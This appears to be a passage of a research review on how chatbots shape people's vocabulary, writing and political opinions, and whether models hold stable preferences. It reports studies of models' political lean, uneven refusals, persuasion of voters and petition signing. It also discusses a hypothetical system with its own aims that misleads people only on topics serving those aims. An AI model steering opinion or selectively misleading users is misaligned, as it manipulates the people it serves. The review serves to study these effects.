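*Model Misalignment and Language Change* doesn't establish a cause, because comparing two periods can't separate exposure to AI from ordinary language change or new topics of conversation. Use of "align" rose by 37 per cent in these podcasts, perhaps partly because technology podcasts began to discuss AI alignment. Yakura and colleagues have a stronger case for causation because they predicted each word's trend and tested other dates. But their method assumes that ChatGPT didn't affect the comparison words,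 which they can't guarantee. They also can't tell whether a speaker picked up "delve" from a chatbot, from an article that a chatbot had helped to write, or from another guest.

### An experiment on borrowed words

Yakura and colleagues tested whether talking to a chatbot is enough to change someone's vocabulary. They preregistered the experiment, publishing their plan before collecting the data. In each of 12 rounds, participants questioned a chatbot to work out which of six pictures it was looking at, then described that picture aloud. The chatbot had secret instructions to use one word from each of nine pairs of synonyms, such as "mug" with some people and "cup" with others.

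During the game, participants used a given word 61 per cent of the time if the chatbot had used it and 17 per cent if the chatbot had used its synonym. They then spent three minutes on arithmetic and visual puzzles before describing new pictures with no chatbot present. In these descriptions, the figures were 58 and 23 per cent. When participants finally had to choose between the two words for a picture, they chose the chatbot's word 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance.

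The researchers assigned the words at random, so the chatbot must have caused the difference. The effect is large, but about the same size as when people pick up words from each other. The experiment tracked it only from one part of a single session to the next, so it doesn't show that anyone still said "mug" the following week. Participants also had a good reason to reuse the words for similar pictures, because those words had worked well as labels in the game.

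The chatbot in the experiment also differed from a normal one because it was instructed never to repeat a participant's synonym. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (2026), an analysis of real conversations with ChatGPT, found that the model adapts to its users' words much more than they adapt to the model's. On a measure of how far each side takes up the other's nouns beyond chance, ChatGPT scored 0.442 and its users 0.141. If you say "cup" to an ordinary assistant, it will probably say "cup" back, so you will have no new word to borrow. The experiment therefore shows that people can borrow words from a chatbot, but it probably overstates how often they do.

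### Text that models wrote or edited

Changes in writing are much larger than changes in speech, but they are harder to interpret, because a chatbot may have supplied the words. Several findings suggest that editing and drafting by models account for much of the change:

- *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025) found that words associated with language models increasingly occur together in the same papers, as one would expect if a model had worked on the whole text.
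- In research that *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) reviews, student reports became more formal and more positive after ChatGPT's release. When researchers had a GPT model rewrite older reports, several of the same changes appeared.
- One method in *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) puts the share of Korean abstracts that a model had processed at 42 per cent in 2025 and 72 per cent in 2026.

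With shares that high, journals can no longer tell us much about how their authors would write unaided.

The same problem affects the largest study of variety in writing, *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025). It used over 880,000 texts and reports that language models reduce the variance of writing complexity, or how much texts differ in complexity, by 21–50 per cent. The figure comes from texts that models rewrote, including 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 computer science abstracts from before ChatGPT, which the researchers gave to GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro to polish. It measures the effect of a model's editing and doesn't show that people's own writing has become that much less varied.

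Sourati and colleagues also followed real publications over time. After ChatGPT's release, variance declined faster than before in Reddit stories and computer science abstracts, and it began to fall in local news articles, where it had been rising slightly. Variance in the abstracts was already declining before the release. The share of text that a detector attributed to AI helped predict later falls in variance for the abstracts and the stories, but not for the news. The result for the stories is tentative because it relies on a statistical model that looks back 20 months in a series of only 83.

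Variance can fall across a whole publication without any writer changing their habits. If a share *q* of texts goes through a model that reduces variance by a fraction *d*, and the model leaves average complexity unchanged, then:

- fall in overall variance = *q* × *d*

With 30 per cent of texts edited and a reduction of 40 per cent, overall variance falls by 12 per cent.

### When editing changes the argument

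A model's edits can change what a text claims as well as its style. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 100 people wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. The researchers gave a randomly chosen 55 of them access to a chatbot, and about half of those relied on it heavily. Heavy use was associated with a nearly 70 per cent increase in essays that took neither side. Heavy users were also more likely to say that their essay was less creative and not in their own voice.

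However, participants chose how much to use the chatbot, and people with no strong view may have been more willing to let it write for them. Some of their essays might have been neutral even without it. The finding is also about what the essays argued, which may not match what their writers believed afterwards.

A second test avoids the problem of self-selection. Abdulhai and colleagues took 86 essays about self-driving cars that students wrote in 2021, along with expert feedback on them. They had three models revise the essays and compared the results with the students' own revisions. The students made small changes in many directions, while the models made larger changes that moved the essays in a common direction, even when told only to fix the grammar. In one such case, a student's statement that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks became a statement that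 the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits.

Sourati and colleagues, by contrast, found that rewriting mostly preserved meaning, with 87 per cent of texts scoring above 0.95 on a similarity scale with a maximum of 1. The two results are compatible because such scores compare numerical summaries of a text's content, and two essays on self-driving cars can score as very similar while reaching opposite conclusions. The studies also used different models and instructions.

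AI-edited text can affect an institution's decisions even if it doesn't change its authors' opinions. An outside analysis classed 21 per cent of the peer reviews at ICLR 2026, a leading machine learning conference, as AI-generated or heavily AI-edited. Abdulhai and colleagues found that these reviews gave scores one point higher on average, and put less emphasis on clarity and significance and more on reproducibility and scalability. Reviewers who use AI may already be more lenient, so the model may not have caused the whole difference. But if it caused even part of it, the model's tendencies affected which research the conference published.

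### Where the overused words come from

Several stages of development could make a model overuse a word. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) considers the algorithm, the settings used to generate text, an association between certain words and scientific writing, and the human ratings used in post-training. It concludes that separating their effects is not straightforward.

In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), Juzek and Ward then tested the ratings explanation on Llama, a Meta model family released in versions from before and after post-training. They gave both versions the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts and had them write the rest. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words before post-training and 51.4 times afterwards, and "underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9. Of the 814 words that the later version used significantly more often than the earlier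 one, 813 were also more common in its text than in the abstracts' real second halves.

This comparison shows that the overuse begins in post-training, but not whether the ratings cause it, because post-training includes other steps. So Juzek and Ward imitated the rating process. They had the model write hundreds of versions of the same abstracts and made 30 pairs of similar length, in which one version contained many of the overused words and the other few. They recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa because companies often hire raters in poorer countries. Nearly half failed checks on attention or reading speed. The rest chose the version with more of the overused words 52.4 per cent of the time.

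Such a slight preference can still have a large effect on a model. In an idealised account of one common training method, if raters prefer one version with probability *P*, training multiplies the odds that the model writes it instead of the other by:

- [*P* / (1 − *P*)]^(1/*β*)

Here *β* sets how closely the model must stick to its earlier behaviour. With *P* at 0.524 and *β* at 0.1, a common value, the odds rise 2.6-fold, and a second round with the same preference would raise them nearly sevenfold in total. Real training seldom matches the theory exactly, but the calculation shows how a preference that individual raters would hardly notice can become an obvious habit in the model.

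The evidence that human ratings contribute to models' word preferences is good but incomplete. Juzek and Ward tested one family of models, and the paired texts may have differed in sentence structure as well as vocabulary. They also left out versions containing the most notorious AI words, to avoid the backlash against "delve", so the experiment did not test those words directly. They do not know why raters liked the words that were tested. Raters may be younger than the average reader, or they may skim unfamiliar text and treat certain words as a sign of quality.

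All of this supports the view that the vocabulary effects are training artifacts, produced when training amplified small human preferences. Such effects can reverse quickly. In the tests by Yakura and colleagues, editing by GPT-3.5 Turbo multiplied the odds of "delve" by 380 and editing by GPT-4o multiplied them by 40, but editing by GPT-5, released in August 2025, reduced them to 0.7 times the human level.

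### What happens when people recognise a word

Several studies report that words widely associated with AI writing later became less common. *Human-LLM Coevolution* (2025) reports that "delve" and "intricate" began to decline in scientific abstracts after March and April 2024, around the time researchers publicly identified such words as signs of AI. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) tracked 17 typical AI words in papers from a large conference on human–computer interaction. By 2024, 11 were more than twice as common as in 2021–2022, but by 2026 seven of those 11 had fallen below their original level.

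In written text, it is hard to tell whether authors are avoiding words like "delve" or newer models are using them less. An author who has GPT-5 edit a paper will end up with fewer uses of "delve" without trying to avoid it. The timing suggests that avoidance is at least part of the explanation, because the decline in abstracts began before May 2024, when OpenAI replaced GPT-3.5 on ChatGPT's free plan, although paying users already had newer models.

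Speech offers a better test. If people had only stopped encountering "delve", their use of it should have returned towards its expected level. In the podcasts it fell below that level, which suggests that speakers were avoiding a word that might make them sound like a chatbot. This evidence is also shaky, because the drop is statistically clear only in the sample covering all podcast categories. In sports podcasts, "delve" ended 38 per cent below its expected level even though its use had never risen. Either the word's reputation spread to people who had never adopted it, or the synthetic control had become less accurate more than three years after ChatGPT's release.

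Other words have lasted longer. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed above their expected levels in speech. In academic articles, "underscore" kept rising in 2025 while "delve" fell, according to *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026). The conference papers also kept their denser wording and wider vocabulary, features that nobody had publicised as signs of AI. People seem to resist an influence once they can recognise it, so the decline of "delve" is a poor guide to how long a less noticeable influence would last.

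### From words to values

Changes in vocabulary would be more worrying if they showed that people were also absorbing a model's values. Yakura and colleagues ask what more consequential associations and ways of thinking might spread in the same way, but their study doesn't test any. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* draws a parallel with the concern that models may shape moral beliefs, but it also measures only words.

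There are good reasons to doubt that influence on word choice implies influence on opinion. Switching from "cup" to "mug" takes no effort and commits the speaker to nothing, but a person's view about abortion or taxation is tied to their interests, friends and other beliefs, and they may have to defend it. People also pick up a colleague's favourite phrase without adopting the colleague's politics. Exposure differs too, because a model's preferred words can appear in an answer about anything, while its moral leanings show only when a relevant question arises.

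*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reviews evidence that language and thought are partly separate. People with severe aphasia, who have lost most of their language, can still do arithmetic and reason about what others are thinking. People who use the same word may also mean different things by it. In one study the paper cites, 100 people had between 5 and 13 measurably different concepts of a penguin among them, and each person assumed everyone else shared theirs. So even if everyone began to say "fairness" as often as a chatbot does, they could still disagree about what is fair.

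The separation isn't complete. Xie and Alanwar also describe an experiment with Russian speakers, whose language has two basic words for blue. The speakers were faster at telling the two blues apart, but lost this advantage when they did a verbal task at the same time. This suggests that the words people know can affect how they process what they see. But the effect was on the speed of a simple judgement, in people who had used the words all their lives.

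Some words do carry a judgement. Calling the same levy an "inheritance tax" or a "death tax" suggests different attitudes to it, so the spread of such a term would be better evidence about values than the spread of "delve". Researchers could adapt the picture game to test whether values spread with these terms. A chatbot would discuss a city's transport plans with two groups, calling one proposal a "congestion charge" with the first and a "driving tax" with the second, while giving both the same facts and no recommendation. A week later, the researchers would record which term people used and whether they supported the proposal. If people still used the chatbot's term but support was the same in both groups, words would have spread without values. If support differed as well, vocabulary could be an early sign of a change in opinion, at least for terms of that kind.

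The existing vocabulary studies show almost nothing about which values a model would pass on, because a model with entirely different politics would have spread "delve" just as easily.

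## Political opinion: default lean compared with instructed persuasion

To find out whether chatbots pass on political views, researchers need to measure both which way a model leans when it answers political questions and whether its users' views shift in the same direction, because a model can lean heavily without persuading anyone. A model can also change many minds on behalf of a campaign without having any lean of its own.

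### Placing models on a political scale

Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent, and persuasive*, compared 31 models with three groups of Americans. They asked each model to pretend to be a member of Congress voting on 495 bills, a Supreme Court justice deciding 59 cases, and a voter answering 46 questions from a national survey of 60,000 people. For legislators and justices, they used a standard method from political science that puts people who often vote together close to each other on a scale. The models looked different beside each group:

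- Most models fell between the two parties in Congress on the main partisan dimension. On a second dimension, which mostly concerns civil rights and social justice, the median model was more liberal than 86 per cent of congressional Democrats.
- Most models also fell between the liberal and conservative justices.
- Compared with voters, the models were closest to strong Democrats, and even the most conservative ones were to the left of the average woman.

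Part of the explanation is that a single score averages over topics. Mistral Nemo, for example, gave strongly liberal answers on healthcare, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative ones on gun control and the police. Such a model would look liberal on a questionnaire with eight questions on healthcare and two on the police, and conservative if those numbers were reversed. Grok was most conservative on climate, and DeepSeek on government spending.

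Aldahoul and colleagues measured this inconsistency by scoring each conservative answer +1 and each liberal answer −1, then taking the variance. If *c* is the share of conservative answers:

- variance = 4*c*(1 − *c*)

The variance is 0 for someone who always takes the same side and 1 for someone who splits evenly. The median voter scored about 0.8, which corresponds to taking one side 72 per cent of the time. Strong partisans averaged 0.6, or about 82 per cent on one side, and the typical model was about as consistent. A model's overall lean therefore doesn't reliably predict which side it will take on a particular question.

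These scores come from one- or two-word answers that the models gave while playing a role. A model playing an American voter may be predicting what such a voter would say. In an ordinary conversation, the same model might present both sides or decline to answer.

### Where the lean comes from

In *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) let 18 models answer more freely, asking them about Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's policies on 45 topics. The models refused to answer questions about the harm done by Biden's policies 36 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for Trump's. They also wrote more about the benefits of Biden's policies than those of Trump's. In a mock election, 16 of the 18 models chose Biden in all 100 rounds.

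For three of the models, the researchers could also test the base version, which has not been through post-training. They scored how positive the wording of each answer was, then compared the scores for the two candidates. On questions about benefits, the gap in Biden's favour rose from 0.070 in the base versions to 0.159 in the post-trained versions. On questions about harm, it rose from 0.012 to 0.117. Post-training seems to have strengthened a lean that was already there.

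The mock election supports this less clearly. The base version of Mixtral chose Trump 53 times out of 100 and the finished version never did, but both versions of Qwen chose Biden every time. The base version of Llama 3 chose Trump 15 times, but only when his name came first in the question, so it may just have been picking whichever candidate was listed first.

Potter and colleagues don't know what caused the lean. The text on today's web may be more liberal than older text, or some goal of post-training may be responsible. They cite a study in which models became more left-wing after training on data meant to make them truthful. The cause matters for a forecast because a lean produced by training for truthfulness could last as long as developers want truthful models, while one that comes from raters' tastes could disappear in the next version.

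Newer models also lean politically, at least on some subjects. *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4o's summaries of a wide range of historical events, including anti-union protests and anti-Black race riots, tended to have a liberal slant. Hewitt and colleagues cite research showing that different models' political biases are highly correlated. But none of these studies compares a newer model with its own base version, so we can't tell from them whether post-training still strengthens the lean.

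Governments may also push models away from a left-wing lean. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, cite Trump's executive order against "woke AI" in the federal government. A developer that wants federal contracts now has a commercial reason to reduce that lean or hide it.

### What models do to opinion unasked

The six models in *DeliberationBench*, which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, produced net shifts in opinion that correlated with those in deliberative polls. The correlation held for American politics (p = 0.02) and for AI policy (p = 0.01). Participants who chatted about travel instead showed no such pattern, so discussing the topic must have caused the correlation. Participants liked some models much more than others, but this made no clear difference to how their opinions changed.

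The average individual change of 0.94 points that Hewitt and colleagues report for American politics is not a net shift. Ordinary inconsistency could produce a figure that large even if the chatbots had no effect. Suppose nobody's real view changes, but each answer varies randomly around that view with a standard deviation of *σ*. If the variation follows a normal distribution:

- average individual change = 2*σ*/√π ≈ 1.13*σ*
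- net shift = 0

With *σ* at 0.83 on the 0–10 scale, the average individual change is 0.94, and the net shift on a question can't exceed that.

In 2024, while Biden was still a candidate, Potter and colleagues had 695 registered voters discuss the election with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 or GPT-4 Turbo over five exchanges. The models had instructions to talk about the candidates' policies but not to persuade anyone. Another 240 people wrote down their own political thoughts instead. Everyone divided 100 points between the two candidates before and after. Those who had talked to a model gave Biden between 1.5 and 2.3 points more than the writers did, depending on the model.

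Trump supporters raised Biden's share from 8.1 to 10.6 points on average, and neutral participants raised it from 50 to 54.2. Biden supporters stayed at 93.1. If talking to a chatbot had only made people less certain, Biden supporters should also have moved towards the middle.

A stronger lean toward Biden did not bring a larger effect on voters, even though the models' lean is the obvious explanation for that effect. Llama 3 favoured Biden most in conversation and had the smallest effect, while GPT-4 favoured him least and had the largest, though the differences between the three models' effects are well within the margin of error. Some Trump supporters noticed the bias and became more committed to Trump, which may have weakened the effect of the more openly partisan models.

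Just reading a slanted text can also shift people's opinions. Shu and colleagues gave 1,912 Americans summaries of two events, a general strike in Seattle in 1919 and student protests in 1968 that led to the creation of ethnic studies departments. Some people read Wikipedia's account, and others read one of three versions by GPT-4o. For the default version, the researchers told the model only to act as a historian and teacher. People who read that version then answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, and their answers were 0.10 points more liberal on a five-point scale than those of Wikipedia's readers.

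That effect is small, and it was statistically significant for the whole sample but not for liberals, moderates or conservatives separately. It was also measured against Wikipedia, which may have its own slant. Both events were left-wing protests, so any sympathetic account of them might make readers more liberal. GPT-4o's liberal slant on anti-union protests is evidence against that explanation, but the researchers did not test how those summaries affected readers.

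Aldahoul and colleagues found a larger effect in an experiment with 1,500 people. Participants answered four policy questions, and the researchers randomised whether they had to talk to a chatbot for at least three minutes before each one. The researchers did not tell the chatbots to persuade, but they chose models with extreme views on the topic. Talking to a chatbot made people 5 percentage points more likely to give the chatbot's own answer. The effect reached 7 points on immigration and 8 points on the police. About two thirds of participants' messages asked for information, and only 3.5 per cent asked for the chatbot's position.

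A typical model would probably have less effect than one picked for its extreme views. The 5 pp figure measures movement towards the chatbot's answer, whatever that answer was, so it isn't a shift to the left or the right. If half the chatbots were liberal on their topics and half were conservative, people could move 5 pp towards them without changing the overall balance of opinion.

### Chatbots with instructions to take a side

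Shu and colleagues also had GPT-4o write summaries with a liberal or conservative slant, while keeping the facts accurate. Compared with people who read Wikipedia, readers of the liberal version were 0.21 points more liberal, and those of the conservative version were 0.11 points more conservative. The liberal version affected people of every ideology, but the conservative one had a clear effect only on conservatives.

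All three versions were measured against the same comparison group on the same outcome, so this is the cleanest available comparison of default and instructed influence. The default summary had about half the effect of the liberal one. Its effect was about as large as the conservative summary's, but in the opposite direction. Because these estimates are small, the true ratios could be quite different.

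In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested how talking with a partisan chatbot affects political decisions. They used a neutral version of GPT-3.5 and two partisan ones, which, according to GeekWire, were told to respond as a radical left-wing Democrat or a radical right-wing Republican. The 299 participants did not know which version they had. In one task, they played a mayor dividing money between public safety, education, veterans and welfare, and discussed their budget with the chatbot. Republicans who had the liberal chatbot cut public safety's share of the budget by 6.6 points and raised education's by 5.0. Democrats who had the conservative one cut education's share by 5.7 points and raised veterans' by 5.5.

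The neutral chatbot also moved members of both parties in a liberal direction when they discussed obscure topics that liberals usually support, such as the Lacey Act on wildlife trade. The liberal chatbot had no measurable effect on those topics beyond the neutral one's. Comparing the partisan chatbots with the neutral one therefore hides any influence that all three shared.

The liberal and conservative chatbots used similar rhetorical techniques but stressed different considerations, such as fairness or security. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tried to isolate the effect of this framing. Its chatbots gave the same facts about American defence spending but appealed to different values, and the preferences of 336 participants moved in the directions the chatbots favoured. More than half of the liberals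 who talked to the chatbot that favoured higher spending resisted it, and some hardened their original position. However, 178 of the 514 people who signed up did not finish or exchanged too few messages, and people who disliked the chatbot's message may have been more likely to quit.

The largest trials are closer to real campaigning. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), chatbots argued for a candidate before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the American trial of 2,306 participants, the chatbot that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. That was about four times the effect of video advertisements in earlier elections, according to 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections*. The Star's *Studies* (2025) reports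 that opposition supporters in Canada and Poland moved by up to 10 points.

Lin and colleagues also asked how people would vote if the election were that day. In Canada, the share choosing Mark Carney was 8.4 pp higher after talking to the chatbot that supported him than after talking to the one that supported Pierre Poilievre. Much of the pro-Poilievre chatbot's effect seems to have depended on facts. It raised his share by 7.2 pp when it could argue freely, but by only 2.5 pp when it was told to avoid facts and evidence.

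About a third of the initial effect in the American trial remained more than a month later, according to the study's published peer review file, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (Rand, 2025). If voters had an equally effective conversation every month, and two thirds of the accumulated shift faded between conversations, the total would level off at 1.5 times the first shift, or about 5.9 points instead of 3.9. But if the effect that remained after the first month lasted for years, repeated conversations could produce a much larger shift. AlphaGalileo's press release about the history summaries, *AI's hidden bias*, suggests that the summaries' modest effects could compound in frequent users, but Shu and colleagues measured opinions only once.

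According to Vargiu and Nai's *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025), *The Levers of Political Persuasion* was broader, covering over 91,000 conversations on 707 political issues. They also warn that chatbots were less accurate when arguing for right-wing positions, despite being instructed to be truthful. A model's ordinary tendencies can therefore affect what it says even when someone else has chosen which side it argues.

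These results all come from experiments that people had agreed to join. Participants in the election trials knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), and a voter at home could end the chat. But *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* found that newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, could get British adults to sign a real petition with their own names and email addresses. Hackenburg and colleagues found AI more persuasive than human experts, so a campaign would have a reason to use it.

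### Whether warnings protect people

DiGiuseppe and Robison tested whether people resist a chatbot once they suspect it of bias. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held a view that most academic economists reject, for instance that tax cuts pay for themselves. They instructed ChatGPT to talk each participant out of that view truthfully in three exchanges. Before the conversation, some participants read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. A stronger version of the warning added a photograph of Sam Altman with a politician from that party.

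Agreement with the mistaken view fell by 1.20 points on a 0–4 scale among people who saw no warning, and by 0.86 points among those who read the strong warning. The strong warning therefore reduced persuasion by 28 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 16 to 40), and the lighter warning reduced it by 23 per cent. People who read the strong warning also wrote more and argued back more, so they seem to have resisted the chatbot rather than ignored it.

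Warnings of bias therefore help people resist persuasion, but the chatbot kept most of its influence. The warnings also reduced that influence when the chatbot was presenting the consensus of economists. Democrats and Republicans received opposite warnings about the same model, and both groups became harder to persuade. If politicians routinely accuse chatbots of bias, people may become more resistant to accurate information as well as to manipulation.

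Fisher and colleagues found that people who recognised a chatbot's bias were influenced about as much as those who did not. However, they asked about bias only after the conversation, and the comparison was not randomised and was too small to detect a modest difference. Noticing a bias after changing your mind may also reduce its influence less than expecting it beforehand. About 54 per cent of people who used a partisan chatbot identified it as biased, even though its instructions were extreme. A mild default lean would presumably be harder to spot.

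### Which numbers can be compared

The table puts the main results side by side. The first four rows concern default influence, and the others concern instructed persuasion.

| Study | Instruction to the model | Comparison | Outcome | Effect | When measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hewitt and colleagues | Discuss a policy topic | Chat about travel | Views on 65 proposals, 0–10 | Net shifts correlate with those in deliberative polls | Straight after |
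| Potter and colleagues | Discuss the candidates' policies | Writing down one's own thoughts | Biden's share of 100 points | +1.5 to +2.3 points | Straight after |
| Shu and colleagues, default | Write as a historian and teacher | Wikipedia | Liberal opinion, 1–5 | +0.10 | Straight after |
| Aldahoul and colleagues | None to persuade, but models had extreme views | No chatbot | Share giving the chatbot's answer | +5 pp | Straight after |
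| Shu and colleagues, slanted | Write with a liberal or conservative slant | Wikipedia | Liberal opinion, 1–5 | +0.21 or −0.11 | Straight after |
| Fisher and colleagues | Respond as a partisan | The person's own earlier budget | Share of the budget | Up to 6.6 points | Straight after |
| Lin and colleagues, US | Argue for a candidate | Chatbot for the rival | Share choosing the candidate | +2.2 to +3.1 pp | Straight after |
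| Lin and colleagues, Canada and Poland | Argue for a candidate | Chatbot for the rival | Share choosing the candidate | +6.3 to +9.8 pp | Straight after |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | Argue for the economists' view | The person's own earlier answer | Agreement with a mistaken view, 0–4 | −1.20, or −0.86 after a strong warning | Straight after |

The comparison column causes the most trouble. When researchers compare two opposing chatbots, the difference includes the effects of both. Suppose a model's default lean moves people *L* points to the left, and instructions to take a side move them a further *I* points in the chosen direction. If the two simply add up:

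- effect of the left-wing chatbot = *L* + *I*
- effect of the right-wing chatbot = *L* − *I*
- difference between them = 2*I*

The default lean cancels out of the difference, which is twice the effect of the instructions. In Canada, the difference in Carney's share was 8.4 pp, while his share rose by 5.0 pp among people who talked to the pro-Carney chatbot. Shu and colleagues had a separate comparison group, so their results can be split into the default lean (*L*) and the effect of the instructions (*I*). The average of +0.21 and −0.11 gives an *L* of 0.05, and half the difference gives an *I* of 0.16. The default summary itself gave an *L* of 0.10, but the estimates are too imprecise to tell whether the two values of *L* differ.

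Averages and shares can also change by different amounts in the same data. In the experiment by Potter and colleagues, Biden's average share rose by only 1.6 points among people who talked to a model, from 50.8 to 52.4, but his lead in voting intentions grew from 0.7 to 4.6 points, because many neutral participants needed only a small change in opinion to choose a side. Aldahoul and colleagues found a change of 5 percentage points in shares, so their result does not show that their chatbots were more than twice as persuasive.

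The largest number in the table, a fall of 1.20 points on a 0–4 scale, equals 30 points on a 0–100 scale. It is the least comparable with the other results because DiGiuseppe and Robison selected people who held a mistaken view, and some would have expressed it less firmly when asked again, even without a conversation. The 28 per cent reduction is more reliable because it compares groups that all went through the same selection.

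Trump supporters moved 2.5 points towards Biden after talking to models that had not been instructed to persuade them, and 3.9 points towards Harris after talking to one instructed to argue for her. The candidates, models and questions differed, so the comparison is rough and the ratio means little. But default influence on voters may not be negligible compared with instructed persuasion.

### What an operator could do and what a model does unasked

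The operator is whoever deploys a model and writes its standing instructions, such as a company, a party or a government. Trials in which a model is instructed to persuade people show what an operator could achieve, so they are good evidence for Amodei's scenario of an unscrupulous leader. They provide almost no evidence about what the AI would favour by itself, because the same model was instructed to argue for Harris with some people and for Trump with others.

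Default trials test what a model does when nobody has asked it to persuade, so they are the relevant evidence for Altman's fear of accidental persuasion. So far they have found small effects, measured immediately afterwards, from models that mostly lean left compared with American voters. They can't show whether the models would pursue a political outcome by other means, or whether later models would lean the same way.

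It can be hard for outsiders to tell a default lean from instructed persuasion. A company could write a political slant into a model's standing instructions, which users would not see. Researchers who tested the finished product would record the slant as default influence, even though someone had chosen it. They would need to see the instructions, or test the model without them, to know whether the slant was deliberate.

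### Whether informing people counts as steering

Hewitt and colleagues propose deliberative polls as a standard for legitimate influence, because people in them mostly change their minds for reasons they accept. Two people who disagree about taxes can both endorse that process. If chatbots shift people's opinions in the same direction as deliberative polls do, the shift is probably due at least partly to information.

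The match between the chatbot conversations and the deliberative polls is only partly reassuring, because experts choose the polls' briefing material and a chatbot may produce the same result in a different way, such as through flattery. The gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points on the 0–10 scale in the polls but did not measurably change after the chatbot conversations.

A correlation can also miss a steady lean. Suppose deliberation moves opinion on three proposals by −4, 0 and +4 points, where positive numbers mean a move to the left. If a chatbot moves opinion on the same proposals by −1, +3 and +7 points, the correlation between the two sets of shifts is 1. But the chatbot moves average opinion 3 points to the left, while deliberation leaves it unchanged.

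It seems reasonable to call influence "steering" when, given the same evidence, the opinions people end up with depend on what the influencer or its operator prefers. By that definition, a chatbot that changes a million minds by explaining how ranked-choice voting works is not steering them. But accurate information can also steer people. The slanted history summaries contained accurate facts, and they still moved readers in opposite directions because they differed in emphasis.

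Researchers could test whether a chatbot is informing people or pushing them towards a view by inventing a city and a bus scheme. One group would discuss the scheme with a chatbot given documents showing that the scheme worked, and another would use the same chatbot with documents showing that the scheme failed. If the chatbot was only informing people, support should rise in the first group and fall by a similar amount in the second. If support rose in both, the chatbot would be pushing people towards the scheme whatever the evidence.

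A system with its own aims might also inform people fairly about almost everything and mislead them only on the few subjects relevant to those aims. *DeliberationBench* partly tests for this, because 34 of its 65 proposals concern how chatbots should behave, and the opinion shifts on those also matched deliberation. For later models, any individual proposals on which a model departs from deliberation will be more informative than the overall correlation. Hewitt and colleagues would be especially concerned about departures that benefit the company that made the model.

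## Whether models have stable preferences to pass on

A model's answers about candidates or taxes help predict a later system's conduct only if they reflect a more general preference. A stable preference holds across tasks, wordings and situations. To carry over to a superintelligence, it would also have to persist from one version of a model to the next. Researchers have tested both conditions, mostly by making models choose between pairs of outcomes.

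### Inferring preferences from forced choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) developed the method that most of the later studies use or criticise. They show a model two short descriptions of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and ask which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They ask many times, swapping the order of the options because the order can affect the answer, and count how often the model chooses each outcome. "Prefer" here describes a pattern of choices and doesn't imply that the model feels anything.

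A Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, puts all the outcomes on one scale. It assumes that each outcome has a utility that varies from one choice to the next, following a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², and that the outcome with the higher utility wins. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is then:

- P(*x* over *y*) = Φ[(*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) / √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²)]

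Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. Suppose that curing a rare disease has a mean utility of 1.5 and a variance of 0.36, while saving a forest has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.64. The difference between the means is 1, and the square root of the summed variances is also 1, so the model should choose the cure with probability Φ(1), or about 84 per cent of the time.

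Researchers look for the means and variances that best fit all of a model's choices. A good fit suggests that the choices follow a single ranking. If a model usually chose the cure over the forest, the forest over a museum and the museum over the cure, no set of means could reproduce all three choices.

The scale also gives exchange rates between outcomes, which can change while the ranking stays the same. If zero stands for no change in the world, the cure is worth three times as much as the forest. Suppose the forest's mean rises to 1.0 when the model is writing a newspaper article. The model still chooses the cure more often, 69 per cent of the time, but the cure is now worth only 1.5 times as much as the forest.

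### Coherence and scale

Mazeika and colleagues collected choices among 500 outcomes from 23 models and found that larger models were more coherent. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of randomly chosen sets of three outcomes formed a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Tossing a coin for each choice would produce cycles 25 per cent of the time. Larger models also valued gambles closer to the average utility of their possible results. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option they had ranked highest more than 60 per cent of the time.

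More capable models also had more similar utilities, which Mazeika and colleagues think may come from overlapping training data. Some of the exchange rates were disturbing, such as the one implied by GPT-4o's choices, which was about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Yet the same model's answer to a direct question might be that it favours no country. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models develop value systems as they grow.

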